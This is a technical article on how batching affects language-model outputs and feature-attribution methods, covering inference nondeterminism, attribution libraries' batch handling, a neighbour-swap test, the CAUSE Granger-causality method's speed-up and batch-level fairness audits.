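Thinking Machines Lab showed that small rounding differences can change a large language model's answers. It asked a model the same question 1,000 times, with the model always choosing its most probable token, and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate speed test on a smaller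 model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the faster of the lab's two versions, up from 26 seconds without them.

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared the outputs of five models across batch sizes and found that the chosen token changed at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps, counting only steps before the two texts had diverged. Most changes occurred where two tokens were nearly tied. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports a similar rate, 1.0% of prompts, when a prompt ran in a batch of 50 instead of alone. Logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, shifted by an average of 0.28 at the most affected token.

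These small rates add up over a long answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models the 1,319 problems of a school mathematics test at three levels of server load. The response text changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, and the final answer changed on 33 and 16. Accuracy barely changed (93.7% to 94.0% for the first model) because some answers went from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. An average over many instances can therefore look stable while individual outputs differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports larger differences, of up to 9,000 tokens per response, but its settings also vary the type and number of processors, so batch size alone can't account for them.

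How often batching changes a model's output depends heavily on the number format. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model over 32,640 steps, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed 320 times in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, 45 times in float16, which rounds more finely, and never in the 32-bit format. Repeating the unbatched run changed nothing, so batching caused the changes.

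They also found that the effect happens to disappear at some text lengths and batch sizes. In bfloat16, texts of 512 tokens gave the same results at every batch size they tried. At 384 tokens, a batch of 32 changed nothing, but batches of 8 and 16 changed more than half the steps. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) likewise reports groups of batch sizes that give identical outputs. Passing a check at one length and one batch size is therefore weak evidence of invariance.

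Software advertised as batch-invariant is also worth checking, because its outputs can still vary with the batch. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the logits of the same prompts across batches in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the logits matched in 177 of 296 comparisons in vLLM's default mode, and in all 296 in both programs' batch-invariant modes. On Gemma 3 4B, the logits in those batch-invariant modes matched in only 193 to 256 comparisons, depending on the program and its settings. With the paper's own system, which fixes every kernel in advance, they matched in all 296 for both models.

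Invariance has usually made inference slower. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing reproducible output cut a server's throughput by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels. Xin and colleagues measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token for the special modes of vLLM and SGLang, but only 1.04 to 1.17 times for their own system, which keeps the fast kernels and fixes the few values through which the batch affects kernel choice. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed shape, so its kernels only need to give the same result regardless of position within that shape.

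None of these fixes removes coupling in the model itself. Xin and colleagues assume that each output is mathematically a function of its own input, but they note that this fails on servers that store activations in an 8-bit format with one scaling factor for the whole batch, set from the values in it. A large value in one request then changes the rounding in all the others. A separate factor for each token, or a fixed one, avoids this.

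Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, offers evidence that the kernels are the cause. He examined whether batching alters a model's decision to refuse a harmful request, where a changed output matters more. Of 55 cases where an automatic scorer had recorded a change, 22 changed again under vLLM's normal kernels and none under its batch-invariant ones. The effect is rare, though. Of 63 candidate changes he reviewed by hand, only 17 were real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%.

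These studies measured only outputs, but the consequences for attribution follow from how the methods work. The largest risk is explaining one output in the batch and a different one in the separate run. This happens when a program targets whichever token or class scores highest and batching reverses a near-tie. Recording the target once and using it in both runs prevents the mismatch.

Gradients can also change sharply when an output barely changes. The derivative of ReLU(z) is 1 when z is 0.001 and 0 when z is −0.001, so a rounding difference can switch a unit's contribution to the gradient on or off. Plain gradients show the full effect of this switch, while Integrated Gradients with 50 points is less sensitive because a switch at one point affects only one of the 50 gradients it averages.

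Gradient scores can differ between two runs of an identical batch. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a language model's forward pass gives the same result whenever the same batch is repeated, but that a common implementation of the backward pass through attention, the step that combines information across tokens, adds numbers in whatever order the processor's cores finish. Kernels designed only for generating text won't prevent these differences. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant and deterministic kernels for both training and inference, so reproducible backward passes are feasible, at least for a developer that writes its own kernels.

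In perturbation methods, rounding the sum of a batch's outputs can hide a change in one of them. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. If the outputs add up to 300 and occluding a feature lowers one of them by 0.5, the rounded sum is still 300 and the feature gets a score of zero. In the 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers in this range is about 0.00003, so the change survives. Gradient methods avoid this error because the derivative of the sum with respect to each output is 1 regardless of rounding.

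## How do software libraries explain many instances in one pass?

If a model treats its instances separately, a program can explain a whole batch by gradient times input in five lines:

```
outputs = model(X)                              # n rows, one column per class
chosen  = [outputs[k, target[k]] for each k]    # one number per instance
total   = sum(chosen)                           # the batch-summed model
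G       = gradient(total, X)                    # one backward pass
scores  = X * G                                 # row k explains instance k
```

In the running example, the rows of X are (1, 2) and (3, 1), the chosen outputs are 2 and 9, and their total is 11. The backward pass returns a table G with rows (4, 1) and (6, 9), and multiplying it elementwise by X gives (4, 2) and (18, 9). The program doesn't need to separate the instances, because G has the same shape as X and each derivative of the total depends on only one instance.

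The second line is easy to forget when the model is a classifier. If the program added up all the class probabilities for each image, the sum would always be 1, so all the gradients would be zero.

Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, lets the analyst specify either one class for the whole batch or a list with one class per instance. In TruLens' *Attribution Methods*, the default target for Integrated Gradients is "max", the largest output. Passing the class number is safer, because batching can change which of two nearly equal outputs is larger.

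### Integrated Gradients with m points

Integrated Gradients needs the gradient at m points on each instance's path. A program can stack all of these points into one larger batch with n · m rows:

```
rows = []
for each position α on the path:
    append B + α * (X - B) to rows              # all n instances at α
G       = gradient(sum of chosen outputs, rows) # n * m rows, one pass
average = sum over α of weight[α] * (the n rows of G at α)
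scores  = (X - B) * average
```

Captum does exactly this. It repeats the list of target classes for every position, so each instance keeps its target along the whole path. By default it uses 50 positions and Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a rule that spaces the positions unevenly and weights them so that m of them integrate any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. The gradient of u²v is quadratic along the path, so two positions are enough for the running example:

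| Position α | Instance | Row of the stacked batch | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.211 | First | (0.211, 0.423) | (0.179, 0.045) |
| 0.211 | Second | (0.634, 0.211) | (0.268, 0.402) |
| 0.789 | First | (0.789, 1.577) | (2.488, 0.622) |
| 0.789 | Second | (2.366, 0.789) | (3.732, 5.598) |

Both positions have a weight of 1/2. The first instance's average gradient is (4/3, 1/3) and the second's is (2, 3), so the scores are (4/3, 2/3) and (6, 3), with no approximation error, whereas twenty evenly spaced points left some. Neural networks aren't polynomials, so some error usually remains. Captum can return the gap from completeness for each instance.

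### Dividing the rows to fit memory

With 200 images and 50 positions, the stacked batch has 10,000 rows, and the library must store the intermediate results for all of them until the backward pass. In the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient memory Issue*, a user ran out of memory this way on a processor with 16 gigabytes. Another user suggested Captum's internal_batch_size setting.

This setting limits the number of rows in each pass. If the limit is 1,000, the program can process five positions for all 200 images at a time and add the weighted gradients to a running total, which takes ten passes. Captum requires the limit to be at least the number of instances, because it splits the work by position and each position has one row per instance. An analyst whose processor can hold only 100 rows must therefore divide the 200 images into two calls.

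Libraries differ in how they batch rows by default. Captum runs all the rows at once. TruLens uses 50 points and splits the rows only if the analyst sets a chunk size. Alibi defaults to 50 steps with an internal batch size of 100, according to Seldon's reference page, *integrated gradients*. Xplique's page of the same name lists a default batch size of 32.

If a model treats rows separately, the chunk size affects only rounding. If a layer normalises across the batch, however, stacking the 50 points on even a single instance's path makes them influence one another, so the scores depend on which points share a chunk. Running the same explanation with two chunk sizes is therefore an easy way to check for this coupling, and it requires only one instance.

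### How PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX treat several outputs

The backward pass starts from one number, so each of these three neural network libraries needs a rule for handling a request for the gradient of n outputs.

According to TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation*, the library automatically sums multiple targets and returns the gradient of that sum. The guide adds that in an element-wise calculation, this gradient contains each element's own derivative, "since each element is independent", so the derivatives can be read separately.

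TensorFlow's *Advanced automatic differentiation* shows what happens when instances are not independent. Its example has 7 instances with 5 inputs and 6 outputs each. The full table of derivatives, called the Jacobian, has 7 · 6 · 7 · 5 = 1,470 entries, because it includes the derivatives of each instance's outputs with respect to every instance's inputs. If the instances are independent, all but 210 of these entries are zero, and the function batch_jacobian computes only those 210. The guide then adds batch normalisation in training mode, which makes the entries between instances nonzero. The function still returns a table of the expected shape, but the guide warns that its contents "have an unclear meaning". *Structural implications of batch normalization* goes further and states that individual gradients no longer exist with this layer.

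Automatically adding outputs can also mislead when they belong to one instance. In the forum thread *Tape.batch_jacobian() and tape.gradient() give different results*, a user wanted second derivatives and took the gradient of a gradient. For u²v at (1, 2), the gradient (2uv, u²) is (4, 1), and the second derivatives with respect to u alone and v alone are 4 and 0. When given the list (2uv, u²), TensorFlow returns the gradient of the sum 2uv + u², which is (6, 2). Both entries depend on u, so the sum mixes their derivatives.

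PyTorch's documentation for *torch.autograd.grad* describes the result as the "sum of gradients of outputs". The caller specifies this sum by supplying a weight for each output through the grad_outputs argument, and weights of 1 give the plain sum. The page doesn't mention independence between instances, so readers have to know that condition already.

The caller can also use the weights to test directly for coupling. If one instance has a weight of 1 and all others have 0, every row of the gradient except that instance's own should be zero. For two instances and the model that subtracts the batch mean, weights of (1, 1) give only zeros, but weights of (1, 0) give (0.5, −0.5). The −0.5 shows that the first output depends on the second instance.

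The gradient of a sum of outputs is always the sum of their gradients, even when the outputs share every input. Independence is needed only for the next step, in which the program takes row k of that sum to be the gradient of output k. Another PyTorch forum thread, *Is the gradient of the sum equal to the sum*, shows the common confusion of treating independence as a condition for linearity. A user asks why a batch gives the same gradients as a loop over instances, and the reply is that derivatives are linear, provided the outputs are independent.

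JAX's grad function accepts only functions that return a single number, and rejects even an array that contains one number. When a function returns several outputs, the caller can add them up first or use the method in JAX's *The Autodiff Cookbook*, which reproduces TensorFlow's behaviour by starting the backward pass from a vector of ones.

A third option, in JAX, is to write f for one instance, apply grad to it, and use the function vmap to run the result over the whole batch. This is safer than adding the outputs, because f receives only one instance and can't mix in the others. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* recommends combining grad and vmap to compute a separate gradient for each example, and notes that this is harder in other frameworks because they accumulate gradients over the batch. That difficulty applies to weight gradients, not input gradients.

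PyTorch now also has a vmap. The tutorial *per sample grads*, which covers weight gradients, reports speedups of up to 25 times on its example and advises using vmap with functions whose outputs depend only on their inputs.

### Ablation with one number per batch

Adding the outputs is the right first step for a backward pass, but in an ablation library it usually prevents the user from getting separate attributions for each instance. Captum's feature ablation, which works like occlusion, returns attributions with the same shape as the input if the model function returns one number per instance. If the function returns one number for the whole batch, Captum returns a single map whose first dimension is 1.

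In the second case, Captum resets the same feature in every instance at once. In the running example, resetting u in both instances lowers the sum from 11 to 0, as does resetting v, so the map is (11, 11). This map contains only the totals of the separate scores, which are (2, 2) and (9, 9).

The totals can be useful for a table of applicants, where the first column holds every applicant's income. They mean little for photographs, because the same pixel may show a face in one picture and sky in the next. Leaving out the addition solves this, because the function then returns 2 and 9 separately.

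Captum can save time by stacking several altered copies of the batch and testing several ablations in one call. If a function returned one total for the whole stack, the effects of different ablations would merge, so Captum allows only one ablation at a time for such functions. It identifies them by checking whether the number of outputs grows in proportion to the number of rows. The developer aobo-y (2022) proposed this check in Captum's pull request 1091 to replace an assumption that had wrongly ruled out models with several outputs.

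The check tests only the shape of the output. A model with batch normalisation in training mode passes because it returns one output per row, even though its rows interact. Stacking worsens this interaction, because the altered copies of the batch also influence each other.

Captum's perturbation methods did not always return attributions of the same shape. Miglani (2025), in *Fix Lime output dimension in batch forward*, describes a fault in the library's versions of LIME and KernelSHAP. When the model function returned one number for the batch, both methods still produced attributions in the shape of the full input. An analyst with 100 images would have received 100 maps and could easily have mistaken them for 100 separate explanations. The description does not mention wrong values. Miglani corrected the fault in February 2025, so that both methods return one map for the batch in this case,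 as feature ablation and Captum's Shapley value sampling do.

Feature permutation, one of the library's methods, depends on the other instances by design. It replaces a feature's value with the value from another instance in the batch, so it can't run on a single example, according to Captum's documentation. There are therefore no scores from separate single-instance calls to compare with its batch scores. In the running example, swapping u between the two instances changes the first to (3, 2) and raises its output from 2 to 18, a score of −16. If the other instance were (2, 1), the first would become (2, 2), its output would rise to 8, and its score would be −6.

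### A neighbour-swap test

A developer can test a whole pipeline, including the model, the attribution method and any processing of the scores, by explaining one instance in different company:

```
alone  = explain([x])[first row]
with_a = explain([x, a1, a2, a3])[first row]
with_b = explain([x, b1, b2, b3])[first row]
```

The three results should agree. Comparing the last two is the most informative because the batch size and the position of x are the same in both, so any difference must come from the neighbours' content or from randomness. The neighbours in the second batch should be very unlike those in the first, with much larger values or much longer texts, so that even weak coupling is visible.

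First, the developer sets the model to evaluation mode, names the target class, and passes the baseline explicitly so that the program can't compute it from the batch. For methods that use random numbers, she generates the draws for x once and reuses them in all three runs. She also runs the same batch twice before changing anything. If the two results differ by more than rounding error, the likely cause is a random draw she has missed, or dropout, a layer that switches off random units during training.

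The next table shows Integrated Gradients scores for the instance (1, 2) under several faults, with one neighbour at a time. In the last row, the model subtracts the batch mean from u before computing u²v, and the program runs each position on the path separately.

| Fault | Alone | With (3, 1) | With (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.33, 0.67) | (1.33, 0.67) | (1.33, 0.67) |
| Mean of the outputs in place of the sum | (1.33, 0.67) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.67, 0.33) |
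| Scores divided by the largest in the batch | (1, 0.5) | (0.22, 0.11) | (0.5, 0.25) |
| Log-sum-exp in place of the sum | (1.33, 0.67) | (0.13, 0.07) | (0.38, 0.19) |
| Batch mean subtracted from u | (0, 0) | (−1, 0.67) | (0, 0) |

Scores that shrink by a factor of exactly the batch size, whatever the other instances are, suggest that the program takes a mean over the batch. If the other instances change all the scores by a common factor, the program is probably rescaling over the whole batch, either in its final processing or when it combines the outputs. If they change the pattern of the scores as well as their size, the first thing to check is the model itself, most often because it is in training mode. One comparison is not enough, because in the last row the scores with (1, 4) happen to equal those from the separate run.

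Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley's scores depend on the size of the batch, so swapping one neighbour for the other doesn't change them. Only running the instance separately reveals the fault. The developer should therefore try several batch sizes, both odd and even.

Padding causes trouble when the instances differ in length. Programs fill short texts with empty tokens to match the longest in the batch, and a separate input, the mask, marks the tokens the model should ignore. If a model averages the values of its tokens and a text has the values 1, 2, 3 and 2, gradient times input gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.5). If another text in the batch has ten tokens and the program omits the mask, the model divides by 10 instead of 4, and the scores fall to (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2). Replacing the longer text with one of four tokens removes this error, but would not remove an error caused by taking a mean over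 the outputs. In Captum, the mask should be a tensor with one row per instance, because the library repeats such tensors for every position on the path.

An extra run with x moved to the last row can expose random draws that the program takes in row order, and experts that fill up before the last token arrives. The gradient test with weights of 1 and 0 misses a full expert because the derivative between the two instances is zero.

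The comparison needs a tolerance, because different batch sizes can round differently. *Is the gradient of the sum equal to the sum* reports gaps of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ between the loop and the batch, which 32-bit rounding can explain. PyTorch's tutorial allows differences of up to 0.003 plus a tiny fraction of the value. That may suit the weight gradients it compares, but it is too loose for many attributions. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so if its scores add up to 1, the average score is about 0.0003. Most scores could then have the wrong sign and still pass. A tolerance set as a fraction of the instance's largest score avoids this.

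If a gap is hard to judge, the developer can repeat the test in 64-bit arithmetic. A rounding difference of 10⁻⁵ should shrink by several orders of magnitude, while a difference caused by a fault in the code or the model will stay about the same size.

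## How much computation did the property save in the study that named it?

Zhang and colleagues introduced batchability to speed up a search for Granger causality, a relation in which one type of event helps to predict another. In medical records, for example, a drug is Granger causal for headaches if knowing who took it and when makes future headaches easier to predict. Granger causality is weaker than causation, since a falling barometer helps to predict a storm without causing it.

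Their method, CAUSE, first trains a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one event at a time and updates an internal summary of the history. After event i, the network predicts the rate at which each type of event will occur until the next event. Adding up the rate for type k over that interval gives the expected number of type-k events in it, and this number is the output to explain. Call it fₖ(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the history up to event i, and let bᵢ be the same history with the event types blanked out. The statistic for the influence of type k′ on type k is

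Y(k, k′) = Σ Aⱼ(fₖ, xᵢ, bᵢ) / (number of events of type k′),

where the sum runs over all sequences, all predictions i in each sequence, and all events j of type k′ with j ≤ i. In words, Y is the average number of type-k events that the method credits to one event of type k′. It can be negative, because some events make others less likely.

The blanked histories never occur in the data, so the network's outputs for them could be arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training that pushes these outputs towards zero. By completeness, the scores then add up to nearly the whole expected number of events. This can create false links when the penalty is strong. For example, if headaches occur at a constant rate whatever drugs patients take, every drug should score zero, but the method still has to divide the expected number of headaches among the earlier events.

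### Adding predictions within a sequence

Suppose a patient takes drug A, then drug B, then drug A again. Computing Y for headaches directly from the definition takes three calls of the attribution method, one for each row of this table:

| Expected headaches | First dose of A | Dose of B | Second dose of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| After event 1 | 0.2 | | |
| After event 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
| After event 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
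| Total | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Y uses only the totals, which a single call can produce. The network computes all three predictions in one pass over the full sequence. Let Fₖ,ᵢ be the function that takes the full sequence but returns only the prediction after event i. Zhang and colleagues prove that attributing the sum of these functions once gives each event's total over all the predictions.

The proof depends on the empty cells. The prediction after event 1 does not depend on the types of events 2 and 3, so those events score zero under Fₖ,₁ by the null player axiom. In general, event j scores zero under Fₖ,ᵢ whenever j is greater than i. (The prediction does use the time of the next event, which marks the end of the interval, but times equal their baseline values, so they score zero.) By linearity, the program can then add the functions before attributing them instead of adding the scores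 afterwards.

In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues state this condition backwards. They write that Fₖ,ᵢ does not depend on the events "before the i-th event" and set the scores to zero for j < i. Such a network would ignore every event but the latest. The next line of the proof requires the scores to be zero for j > i, which they are, so the result stands. A misprint in the proposition's subscripts also lets the target type vary with i, while the proof and the algorithm correctly keep it fixed.

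A more substantial gap is that the proposition assumes only linearity and the null player axiom, but its argument also requires null player out. In the table's first row, the method explains a history of one event, whereas Fₖ,₁ takes all three events. Zhang and colleagues equate the two sets of scores because the two functions return the same number, and this step requires null player out. The hybrid of Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley lacks that property, so it may treat short and long histories differently and give different scores. Integrated Gradients has the property, so their own computation is sound.

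Because the predictions share inputs, the single call can't return the 0.2, 0.1 and 0 that add up to the first dose's total of 0.3, but Y doesn't use these separate values.

### Adding sequences together

Suppose a second patient takes only drug B, and this dose contributes 0.5. Attributing the two patients' summed predictions in one call gives (0.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.5). This step relies on batch decomposability, and no information is lost because each event belongs to only one patient. The program then averages the scores of each type, so the values of Y are 0.25 for the two doses of A and 0.6 for the two doses of B.

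The full algorithm repeats this for every batch and every target type:

```
totals = 0 for every pair (k, k')
for each batch of B sequences:
    for each target type k:
        target = sum of the predictions of k after every event in the batch
        scores = attribute(target)              # one score per event
        for each event in the batch:
            totals[k, type of event] += score of event
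Y[k, k'] = totals[k, k'] / number of events of type k'
```

The program can't also sum over target types to avoid looping through them, because one patient's headache and rash predictions depend on the same events.

This model consists of a recurrent layer and a small fully connected network, neither of which combines information across sequences in a batch. Sequence lengths vary a good deal in the real datasets, so Zhang and colleagues group sequences of similar length to waste less computation on padding.

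### Counting the calls

With S sequences, an average of N events per sequence and K types, the direct computation needs one call per event and target type, or S·N·K calls. The algorithm needs one call per batch of B sequences and target type, or S·K/B calls. This reduces the number of calls by a factor of N·B, where N comes from adding predictions within a sequence and B from batch decomposability.

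For example, the synthetic Excitation dataset has 1,000 sequences, 250,447 events and 10 types. The direct computation takes about 2.5 million calls. With 16 sequences per batch, the formula gives 625 calls, or 630 if the half-empty last batch counts in full. MemeTracker, which records how phrases spread between 100 websites, has 3,419,399 events in 382,014 short sequences, so the algorithm saves much less. The table applies the formula to four of the five datasets and omits Inhibition, which is almost the same size as Excitation.

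| Dataset | Events per sequence | Direct calls | Calls with B = 16 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation | 250 | 2.5 million | 625 | 4,007-fold |
| Synergy | 178 | 1.8 million | 625 | 2,853-fold |
| IPTV (television viewing) | 517 | 15.5 million | 1,869 | 8,273-fold |
| MemeTracker | 9 | 342 million | 2.4 million | 143-fold |

The saving in arithmetic is smaller than these ratios. A direct call for event i processes only the first i events, so a sequence of 250 events takes 1 + 2 + … + 250 = 31,375 steps of the recurrent network, compared with 250 steps when the program adds the predictions. The arithmetic therefore falls by a factor of about 125, half the reduction in calls. Batching sequences saves no arithmetic, because the processor still processes all 16 sequences. It saves time only while the processor has spare capacity to handle them at once.

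### The measured speed-up

Zhang and colleagues timed the algorithm against a direct implementation, using batches of 1 to 32 sequences with average lengths of 10 to 200 events. The algorithm was more than 1,000 times faster for batches of at least 16 sequences with an average length of at least 100. The speed-up grew almost in proportion to batch size up to 16 and to length up to 150, then more slowly as the graphics processor reached full use. At a batch size of 32 and a length of 200, the algorithm makes 6,400 times fewer calls, but the scale on their chart is marked only up to 2,000.

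Most of this gain came from adding predictions within each sequence, not from batch decomposability. Batching 16 sequences can make the computation at most about 16 times faster, so adding predictions must account for a further factor of at least 60.

Even the factor of 16 depends on a baseline that processes one history at a time. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their footnote on parallel computation, a program can attribute different inputs in parallel anyway. If the direct implementation also processed 16 histories per call, it would need about 157,000 calls on Excitation, and the algorithm's advantage would shrink from 4,007-fold to 250-fold there and from 143-fold to 9-fold on MemeTracker. But with Integrated Gradients, the usual way to process histories in parallel is to add their outputs and take one gradient, which relies on batch decomposability. A fairer test would therefore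 let both programs use the property, and the measured difference would come from the addition within sequences.

On MemeTracker, the whole run, including training, took less than three hours on a server with two graphics processors. Zhang and colleagues used 20 points for Integrated Gradients there instead of 50, giving up some accuracy to fit larger batches in memory. The batches probably held more than 16 sequences, since batches of 16 would have required 2.4 million calls in three hours, or less than 5 milliseconds per call.

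These timings don't show whether the fast scores are correct. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison of batched and separate scores, and the README in their code repository lists a script for each dataset but no such check. The comparison would have taken little extra work, since they had to run the direct implementation to time it. In theory the scores agree up to rounding, but a coding error, such as a mistake in masking the padding, could still make them differ.

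### Accuracy

The study's accuracy tests are indirect evidence against a serious error, because thoroughly mixed-up scores would be unlikely to recover the true links. The table gives AUCs, computed here over pairs of one true link and one absent link. Random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5.

| Dataset | How past events act | CAUSE | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation | Each adds to the rate independently | 0.920 | 0.997 |
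| Inhibition | Each lowers the rate | 0.921 | 0.546 |
| Synergy | Two types have a large effect only together | 0.991 | 0.891 |
| MemeTracker | Unknown; web links serve as a rough guide | 0.623 | 0.539 |

On the Excitation dataset, CAUSE came second to a method built on the Hawkes process, a model in which each past event adds a separate amount to the event rate. A Hawkes process generated the data, so that method's assumptions were correct. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a close second, which seems generous, since CAUSE ranked 8% of the pairs wrongly and the other method 0.3%. CAUSE's greater flexibility helped on the other two synthetic datasets, where events inhibit or reinforce one another. The MemeTracker result is harder to interpret because a link from one website to another is only a rough sign that phrases spread between them.

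### How later work has treated the method

Later criticism has mostly concerned the statistic rather than the batching. *Learning Granger Causality from Instance-wise Self-attentive Hawkes Processes* calls the score "ad-hoc" because it is defined separately from the training objective, and argues that its relation to Granger causality is unclear. The constant-rate example above gives this objection some support. The paper's own model, ISAHP, computes each predicted rate as a background rate plus one term per past event. A forward pass gives every event's contribution directly, so there is no separate attribution step to batch.

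In that paper's experiments, ISAHP reached an AUC of 0.967 on Synergy and 0.835 on MemeTracker, compared with 0.761 and 0.739 for CAUSE. These figures can't be compared with the 2020 ones because the datasets were much smaller, with 5 event types instead of 10 in Synergy and 25 websites instead of 100 in MemeTracker. CAUSE did worse than in 2020 on Synergy and better on MemeTracker, so its accuracy evidently depends considerably on the version of the data.

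*Learning Granger Causality from Instance-wise Self-attentive Hawkes Processes* also criticizes the extra S·K/B attribution calls. With 16 sequences per batch, there would be about 313 calls on its version of Synergy and 13,600 on its version of MemeTracker. ISAHP avoids these calls, but on datasets of this size accuracy is the better reason to prefer it.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose Granger causality, a weaker notion of causality than some other researchers want. *Uncovering Causal Relation Shifts in Event Sequences under Out-of-Domain Interventions* (2025) credits CAUSE with taking the event history into account, but objects that better prediction is not the same as a causal effect of one event type on another. In *Causal Discovery from Event Sequences by Local Cause-Effect Attribution* (2024), Cüppers, Xu and colleagues instead use a model in which individual events trigger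 later ones after varying delays. They show that its direction of cause and effect can be identified even when the effect is immediate.

Math (2026), in *seq2cause*, also queries a trained sequence model, but measures how much knowing one event changes the predicted probability of another. On synthetic sequences with 1,000 event types, this method recovered the links within single sequences with an F1 score of 91%, where F1 combines the share of true links found with the share of reported links that are true. A gradient baseline scored 67% and sampled Shapley values 60%. Math did not include CAUSE in the comparison, so these scores are little evidence of how it would perform. Math labels the gradient baseline "IG" in the results, but describes it in the account of the experiment as input times gradient, not Integrated Gradients.

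The number of event types is a more serious obstacle for CAUSE, because neither form of addition removes the factor K. Math also studies 300,000 sequences of vehicle error codes with 29,100 types. With 16 sequences per batch, computing Y for every pair of types in that dataset would take about 546 million calls.

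## What can an auditor conclude from batch-level attributions?

The statistic in CAUSE averages the scores of individual events. An auditor can likewise average the scores of individual people, for example to learn why a lender's model favours one group of applicants over another. If the attribution method is linear and batch decomposable, every such average can be broken down into the scores each person would get alone.

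### Tracing a gap to individuals

Suppose the model predicts each applicant's chance of repaying a loan. The auditor uses Integrated Gradients, and the baseline for every applicant is the same typical applicant, whose predicted chance is 0.5.

| Applicant | Group | Income | Debt | Years in job | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | +0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ben | A | +0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.8 |
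| Cal | A | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Dee | B | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| Eli | B | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mean of A | | +0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Mean of B | | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Gap | | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

Each person's scores add up to their prediction minus 0.5. Income contributes 0.6 to group A's total, of which 0.4 comes from Ana and 0.2 from Ben.

The gap between the groups is a weighted sum of predictions:

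G = (f(Ana) + f(Ben) + f(Cal))/3 − (f(Dee) + f(Eli))/2.

One call on G returns every person's scores multiplied by a weight of 1/3 or −1/2. The five income scores become 0.13, 0.07, 0, 0.20 and −0.20, which add up to 0.20, the income part of the gap. Dee's income score widens the gap by 0.20 and Eli's narrows it by the same amount. Dividing each weighted score by its weight recovers the original score.

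The baseline's prediction cancels out of the gap between the groups because the weights add up to zero, but only if both groups share a baseline. If group A's baseline had a prediction of 0.6 and group B's had 0.4, the scores would account for only 0.1 of the 0.3 gap, and the other 0.2 would come from the difference between the baselines' predictions.

Even when both groups share a baseline, the choice of baseline affects how much of the gap is attributed to each feature. Let f(u, v) = uv, and suppose everyone in one group is at (2, 2) and everyone in the other is at (1, 2), so the groups differ only in u. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives attributions of (2, 2) and (1, 1), which assigns half of the gap to v. With a baseline of (0, 2), it gives (4, 0) and (2, 0), which assigns the whole gap to u. An auditor who used the first baseline might blame v, even though it is the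 same in both groups.

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit that compares the groups directly. The audit takes each person in one group as the instance and each person in the other as the baseline, and averages the Shapley values over all pairs. The averages add up to the difference between the groups' mean predictions. In the uv example, the baseline is (1, 2), so u again receives the whole gap. Each pair can be a separate instance in a batch, but two groups of 20,000 people make 400 million pairs, whereas a shared baseline requires 40,000 attributions.

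A gap in predictions is also different from a gap in decisions. If the lender approves everyone with a prediction of at least 0.6, the approval rates are 2/3 for group A and 0 for group B. This larger gap is still a weighted sum with one term per applicant, so Baseline Shapley can divide it among the individual applicants, but Integrated Gradients can't because a yes-or-no decision, like the AUC, changes only in jumps.

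### Shapley decompositions of fairness measures

*Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) uses Shapley values to divide the gap in mean predictions between groups, known as the demographic parity difference. The method gives each person's prediction a plus or minus sign according to their group and divides it by that group's share of the population. In the lending example, the shares are 3/5 and 2/5, so averaging over all five people gives weights of 1/3 and −1/2, the same as in G.

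An auditor can measure the gap between groups from averages, but needs the individual scores to find out which applicants account for it. The calculation produces these scores anyway, though Begley and colleagues consider them "less relevant" because group fairness concerns averages.

Their main experiment shows that a single feature's score can reveal little about fairness. They trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then retrained it to suppress the influence of sex. The score for sex fell to zero, but the gap between men and women shrank only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the two models made the same prediction for more than 98% of people. The retrained model relied instead on marital status and family relationship, which are correlated with sex, and their scores rose.

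An auditor can compute the gap between two groups' mean predictions by subtraction, without any attribution method. Attribution adds the division of that gap among features, and the retraining changed this division. Begley and colleagues argue that nobody can hide unfairness from their method because the scores must add up to the gap, but this requirement makes only the total hard to manipulate.

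The score for sex does help answer a narrower question, whether the model uses sex directly. Laberge and colleagues give the example of hiring for a job that involves carrying heavy objects. A model that relies on height and muscle mass would hire more men even if it didn't use sex, and a company might defend that gap as relevant to the job. An auditor who sees only the gap can't distinguish this model from one that penalises women directly.

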